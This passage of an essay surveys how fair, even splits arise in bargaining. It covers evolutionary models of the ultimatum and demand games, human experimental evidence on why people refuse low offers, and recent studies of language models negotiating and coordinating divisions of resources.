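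An updateless agent's position is closer to that of someone behind what Binmore calls the veil of uncertainty. He imagines early hunters who didn't know who would catch something the next day and agreed to share the meat. Each hunter only needed to imagine being lucky or unlucky himself. The agreement is a form of insurance, and a selfish person has reason to join it as long as the others will share too.

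An updateless agent insures only against misfortunes it considers possible. It may favour equal treatment if its prior gives equal weight to both roles, but if it starts out certain that it will always be the stronger party, it has nothing to insure against. For example, a landlord who never thought he could have been a tenant may be updateless and still keep two thirds of the harvest.

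## Fair division in evolving populations and in experiments

Unlike that landlord, every player in many evolutionary models of bargaining takes both roles about equally often. Players in these models have fixed policies and don't reason about fairness. Policies that earn more become more common, because successful players leave more offspring or others imitate them.

### Reputation in the ultimatum game

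*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) describes each policy by the share *p* that a player offers as proposer and the smallest share *q* that she accepts as responder. It excludes policies in which *p* + *q* is more than 1, on the grounds that a proposer should keep at least as much as she would insist on as a responder.

They begin with a simplified game that has only two possible offers, say $4 and $1 out of $10. A stingy player offers $1 and accepts anything. A tolerant player offers $4 and accepts anything. A fair player offers $4 and refuses $1. A fourth policy, offering $1 but refusing it, soon dies out. The table shows what the player in each row earns by playing once in each role against the player in each column.

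| | Against stingy | Against tolerant | Against fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stingy | $10 | $13 | $4 |
| Tolerant | $7 | $10 | $10 |
| Fair | $6 | $10 | $10 |

If proposers know nothing about responders, fairness doesn't last. Tolerant players, who would accept low offers, earn as much as fair ones while nobody makes such offers, so tolerant players can become more common by chance. Once enough players are tolerant, stingy players do better than everyone else and take over.

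Now suppose that proposers sometimes learn that a responder has accepted $1 before, so those who usually offer $4 offer such responders $1 less on average. A fair player then earns $11 against a tolerant one, who earns $9. Tolerant players can no longer spread among fair ones, and a population of fair players becomes stable. A stingy population is stable too, but in a mixture of the two, the fair policy spreads once it makes up more than 30 per cent of the population. Nowak and colleagues show that with random disturbances, such as mutation, fair players replace stingy ones in the long run, even if information about past deals is scarce.

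In the full game, players can offer or demand any share, and offspring inherit their parents' policies with small random changes. When proposers don't know what responders have accepted before, the population evolves towards making and accepting offers of almost nothing. When they have some of this information, a proposer offers the smaller of his usual amount and the lowest amount he knows the responder has accepted. Nowak and colleagues conclude that fairness then evolves, even if the same two players never meet twice.

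Reputation explains why responders benefit from refusing low offers, but not why the fair share should be half. In the simplified game, the same argument works if the high offer is $2 instead of $4. In the full game, the restriction that *p* + *q* can't exceed 1 limits how much responders can demand. If everyone has the same policy and reaches agreement, *p* must be at least *q*, so *q* can't exceed a half. The restriction makes sense for players who regularly change roles, but responders who never propose would have no reason to observe it.

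### Refusals that survive without reputation

Some refusals can persist even if nobody learns who refuses. *Changing behaviour under unfairness* (Arioli, Lucchetti and Valente, 2024) models separate populations of proposers and responders. For example, proposers might offer either $5 or $1, while responders either accept both or refuse $1. Refusing never earns a responder more than accepting, so the proportion who accept everything grows as long as anyone offers $1.

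But the unfair offers may disappear first. A proposer earns more by offering $5 than $1 if fewer than five ninths of responders accept $1. If enough responders refuse $1 at the start, all proposers switch to $5 before the share accepting $1 reaches five ninths. The remaining refusers then lose nothing, because nobody makes the offer they would refuse. If too few refuse at the start, every proposer ends up offering $1 and every responder accepts it.

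Under calibrated refusal, a responder can also accept $1 at most five ninths of the time, for the same reason. That responder keeps to the limit deliberately, whereas in this model the proportion who refuse depends on the starting mix. Once low offers have disappeared, chance could reduce that proportion again. The starting mix also doesn't explain why the surviving offer is half, since Arioli and colleagues define the fair offer themselves. An offer of $3 could survive in the same way.

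Mistakes in learning can also preserve refusals. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) argue that the payoffs in the ultimatum game make responders more prone to error than proposers. A responder who wrongly refuses $1 loses only that dollar, so she has little reason to learn quickly, while a proposer whose offer is refused loses much more. Learning can therefore settle on outcomes in which responders refuse offers they would gain by accepting. According to *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game* (van Schoor, 2025), existing models have established that fairly equal offers and refusals of low offers can be stable together, which matches human behaviour in some respects.

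### Equal demands and the starting mix

The demand game gives a more direct reason for an even split. Suppose all players come from one population and have no separate roles. If everyone demands $6, nobody gets anything. If everyone demands $4, a player who demands $6 does better. Only $5 is the best reply to itself among demands that leave the players with any money. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used this symmetry in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) to explain why equal division is so common.

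A population can still get stuck in an unequal arrangement. Suppose two thirds of players are modest and demand $4, while one third are greedy and demand $6. Modest players always get $4. Greedy players get $6 from modest ones and nothing from each other, so they also average $4. A newcomer who demands $5 succeeds only with modest players and averages $3.33, so fair demands can't spread.

Whether fair players take over depends on the starting mix, because they earn more than modest players only when less than a fifth of the population is greedy. If the three types start out equally common, greedy players quickly decline and fair players eventually take over. But if only a tenth of players are fair at the start, and the rest include twice as many modest players as greedy ones, the fair players die out.

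Skyrms also considered populations in which players tend to meet their own type, perhaps because relatives live near each other. This favours fair players over greedy ones, because only the fair players do well when they meet each other. In the example, if each player meets her own type with probability *e* and otherwise meets someone at random, fair players can invade the unequal mixture when *e* is greater than 2/15, or about 13 per cent. Nobody has to observe anyone's policy, because the pattern of meetings has the same effect.

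Symmetry helps less when people have fixed roles, because a custom that gives landlords two thirds of the harvest is then as stable as an equal one. *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) describes the economist H. Peyton Young's 1993 model of two populations with fixed roles. Players see a sample of past bargains, choose their best reply to it and occasionally make mistakes. In the long run, these mistakes favour the Nash bargaining solution, with each side's bargaining power depending on how many past bargains it can see. Two populations that are alike would split evenly, but better-informed landlords would get more.

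### Obstinate and responsive bargainers

Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, assumes that players can recognise each other's strategies. Obstinate players demand the same amount from everyone. Responsive players work out what the other player will demand and ask for the rest, and when two responsive players meet, they split the sum equally. A responsive player behaves like the adaptive program that Slepnev criticised, which gave in to "always $9".

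In Ellingsen's model, obstinate players who demand $5 can protect responsive ones from exploitation. Suppose a fraction *r* of the population is responsive and everyone else insists on $5. Both types earn $5 in every meeting. A newcomer who demands all $10 succeeds only against responsive players, so she averages 10*r* dollars. This is more than $5 only if *r* is above a half, and smaller demands above $5 need a larger *r* to do better than the even split. The even split is therefore stable as long as more than half the population insists on it.

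A greedy player gains in this model only when others detect her demand and give way. Symmetry again selects $5, the largest demand that succeeds when both players make it. But the model assumes that two responsive players share equally, so it doesn't derive every equal split from self-interest.

Ellingsen found that the result depends on players knowing how much there is to divide. With enough uncertainty, responsive players do better, because they can adjust when a fixed demand would be too high. But their flexibility attracts greedy players, and some bargaining then ends in conflict.

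Dawid and Dermietzel found that even small random changes could disrupt the even split. They simulated 100 players who could demand any whole number of tenths and sometimes imitated more successful players. Each time a player updated her strategy, she had a 1 per cent chance of adopting a random one. When all strategies were obstinate, almost everyone soon demanded half. When Dawid and Dermietzel added the responsive strategy, disagreements and unequal demands kept returning over runs of 50,000 periods.

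Ellingsen's threshold may explain this. Responsive players earn as much as those who insist on $5, so their share of the population can drift above a half, which lets greedy players spread. Tolerant players undermined fairness in the ultimatum game in the same way. In both cases, players who benefit from a fair custom without enforcing it can become common enough to destroy it.

### Reputations that depend on norms

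Reputation can also record whether people followed a rule, not just what they accepted. In their 2024 conference paper *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos studied a game in which a donor can give up 1 unit of payoff to give someone else 5. Everyone knows whose reputation is good and whose is bad. A social norm determines how a donor's choice changes her reputation, and it may depend on whether the donor and recipient belong to the same group.

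In the main version, 90 per cent of the population belongs to one group and 10 per cent to the other. Smit and Santos checked all 65,536 combinations of a norm and a strategy for each group. Only 352 were stable, and in 256 of these, nobody chose to donate. In another 18, both groups ignored group membership. In 68, the minority never donated and the majority treated the groups differently. In the last 10, both groups discriminated.

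Fairness here is the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's, so a society can be fair even if few people help each other. The norms that produced both high fairness and high cooperation used either Simple Standing or Stern Judging to judge behaviour within each group. Under Simple Standing, the only bad act is refusing to help someone with a good reputation. Under Stern Judging, helping someone with a bad reputation is also bad. Like Koons's recursively narrow compliers, Stern Judging therefore penalises people who fail to enforce the norm.

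Smit and Santos simulated 50 agents that learned by trial and error over 250,000 interactions, with the benefit of donating raised to 10 in the main comparison. Some norms that could keep fair cooperation stable in theory often failed to produce it through learning, but Stern Judging remained effective. When donating was less beneficial, success depended on how many agents started out cooperative. In this model, agents can observe each other's public reputations, and the researchers choose the norm. The game has no sum for the agents to divide, so its results concern equal treatment of groups, not whether agents choose an even split.

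### How people play the ultimatum game

According to Nowak and colleagues, in most ultimatum experiments the majority of proposers offer 40 to 50 per cent of the sum, and about half of responders refuse offers below 30 per cent. The next table gives more detailed acceptance rates for offers out of $10. The proposer's average gain is the acceptance rate multiplied by the amount he would keep, and the last column compares this with his gain under calibrated refusal.

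| Offer | People who accept | Proposer averages | Average under calibrated refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | $4.98 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | $4.97 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | $4.96 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | $4.95 |

A selfish proposer who knows these rates should offer $5, although $4 earns him only 6 cents less on average. He should avoid $3, which costs him $1.65. Generous offers therefore don't prove that proposers care about fairness. In one summary of the experiments, 85 per cent of proposers offer at least $4.

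People punish low offers much more severely than calibrated refusal requires. By offering $1 instead of $5, a proposer loses $3 on average against these responders, but only about 5 cents against a calibrated one. The presence of people who accept any offer doesn't fully explain this. If a fifth of responders always accept $1, the others could still accept it up to 44 per cent of the time without making a $1 offer more profitable than a $5 one. Yudkowsky suggests that people refuse often enough that the proposer earns, on average, roughly what he offered them. This fits the offers of $5, $3 and $2 well, but people are more forgiving at $4 and $1 than it implies.

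The averages also don't show that anyone refuses at random. The same table would result if 20 per cent of people accepted any offer, 7 per cent had a threshold of $2, 18 per cent of $3, 34 per cent of $4 and 17 per cent of $5, and the remaining 4 per cent refused even $5. A proposer who can't tell these people apart faces the same odds whether they refuse at random or have fixed thresholds. Experimenters would have to see how the same person responds to the same offer several times to distinguish a random policy from a mixture of fixed thresholds.

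The results also vary between people. Responders who score highly on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people check a tempting first answer, accept $5 about 99 per cent of the time and $4 about 92 per cent. A proposer facing them earns $5.52 on average by offering $4, compared with $4.95 for an even split. If these responders regard $5 as fair, their policy is exploitable at $4 but not at $3, which they accept only about half the time.

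### Why people refuse

In the 2003 experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, people accepted $2 far more readily when the proposer couldn't have offered more. In that case, the low offer didn't show that the proposer had chosen to treat them badly.

Yudkowsky reads this as a sign that people behave somewhat like agents whose policies others can predict, since a policy of refusing $2 benefits the responder only if it could have led the proposer to offer more. People may have learned or evolved such policies in communities where others usually found out how they behaved, as in Nowak and colleagues' model. They might then follow them even in a laboratory where nobody finds out.

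Another explanation is inequality aversion, which holds that people dislike receiving less than others and will give up money to avoid it. Suppose a responder values an offer at the money she receives minus *k* times the gap between her share and the proposer's. She refuses $1 if *k* is above 1/8, and $3 if it is above 3/4. She refuses $4 only if *k* is above 2, which means she would give up more than $2 to close a gap of $1. More than a fifth of people refuse $4, so this simple model implies that very strong aversion is common. It also predicts the same response to $2 whatever else the proposer could have offered, but in the 2003 experiment responses depended on the alternatives. Dislike of inequality may still contribute to refusals, but it can't be the only cause.

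A responder might instead refuse an offer because she doesn't want a rival to get ahead. Nowak and colleagues point out that this makes sense only in very small groups. In a group of *N* people, accepting a share above 1/*N* still raises a player's payoff relative to the group average, so someone with nine competitors should refuse only offers below $1 out of $10. They also mention that people may not fully grasp that they are playing only once, since most everyday bargaining is repeated.

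Reciprocity fits the 2003 result better, because it concerns how people treat each other as well as what they receive. Fehr and Henrich report that a substantial fraction of people repay gifts and punish unfairness even in anonymous, single encounters with strangers, a tendency they call "strong reciprocity". A reciprocator refuses $2 when the proposer could have been fairer, but has less reason to be angry when the proposer had no choice.

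Reciprocity and predictable policies can both be part of the explanation for why people refuse low offers. Anger may make a person refuse, and the tendency may have survived because people prone to anger receive better offers. But the two motives can lead to different choices. Suppose a proposer offers $1 because he believes that the rules will force the responder to accept, and she then learns that she may refuse. His offer didn't depend on how he expected her to choose, so she has no reason to refuse if her policy is meant only to influence offers. A reciprocator might refuse anyway, because he tried to take advantage of her.

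People also seem to follow learned norms about how much is enough. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, proposers could see the responders' binding minimums, yet responders demanded only about half of the sum. Either a shared norm of half or fear that proposers would reject larger demands could explain their restraint. The benefit of having a known policy doesn't by itself explain why they settled on about half.

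### Bargaining between language models

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, paired 23 language models in all 276 possible ways, including each model with itself. One of their games was a demand game over $1, which each pair played for five rounds. After each round, each model saw the other's demand and the reasoning behind it.

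Models earned more when they represented the same texts in similar ways internally. The estimated gain as similarity went from 0 to 1 was 29.9 per cent on one set of texts and between 13.7 and 16.2 per cent on three others. The relationship remained after Potter and colleagues allowed for how far apart the models' demands were. They measured cooperation by each model's total earnings, which doesn't show how often models divided the dollar equally. A pair that always demands 60 and 40 cents earns as much in total as one that always demands 50 cents each.

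Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, used a game in which two players divide disks on a nine-by-nine board without communicating. Both players say who should have each disk. If they agree, that player receives the disk's value; otherwise, both lose a fifth of it. The researchers matched the models' choices with those of 93 students in an earlier experiment.

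A larger version of OpenAI's GPT-oss averaged 28.5 points with ordinary instructions, while the human side averaged 32.0. When the researchers told the model to be greedy, its average fell to 27.3. With ordinary instructions, it performed about as well as a simple cooperative rule that gives each disk to the nearest player. This rule helps avoid disputes, but it divides the value equally only if the disks happen to lie in the right places. The game therefore rewards players for finding the same focal point, whether or not it is fair.

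*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about equal splits. It reports 720 four-round games played by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. In each game, two models shared a supply of resources such as wood and stone, and each had private projects that needed different amounts. Each could send up to five messages before choosing what to take. If their combined requests for any resource exceeded the supply, both got nothing for that round.

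The models asked for equal quantities of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds. In nearly half of these, another allocation would have produced a higher combined reward. Yao and colleagues interpret the equal requests as a shortcut for dividing the resource without finding out what each model needed. Claude split the resource equally most often, in 15.9 per cent of rounds, and GPT-5 mini least often, in 10.7 per cent.

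When Yao and colleagues showed one pair of models each other's projects from the start, wasteful equal splits fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent of rounds, and the models made excessive demands less often. But they reached the best combined reward no more often than before, because they tended to settle on a plan early and keep it.

Abandoning an equal split can increase the combined reward without being fair. A plan that gives one model 90 points and the other 30 has a higher total than one that gives each 50, but it leaves the second model worse off. The models could have made such plans fairer by taking turns receiving the larger reward. But in games where the projects stayed the same, the larger reward went to a different model in only 16.3 per cent of consecutive rounds, and it alternated through all four rounds in only 2.2 per cent of games. Equal quantities of wood may also be worth very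 different amounts to models with different projects.

None of these studies can show that language models discover fairness by predicting each other, because the models learned from human writing. That writing contains many examples of people splitting things evenly, complaining about low offers and explaining why half is fair, so two models may choose an even split because they learned the same custom. Aharon and colleagues improved coordination on one set of questions by asking models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans, which the models could do because they had already learned a good deal about human conventions.
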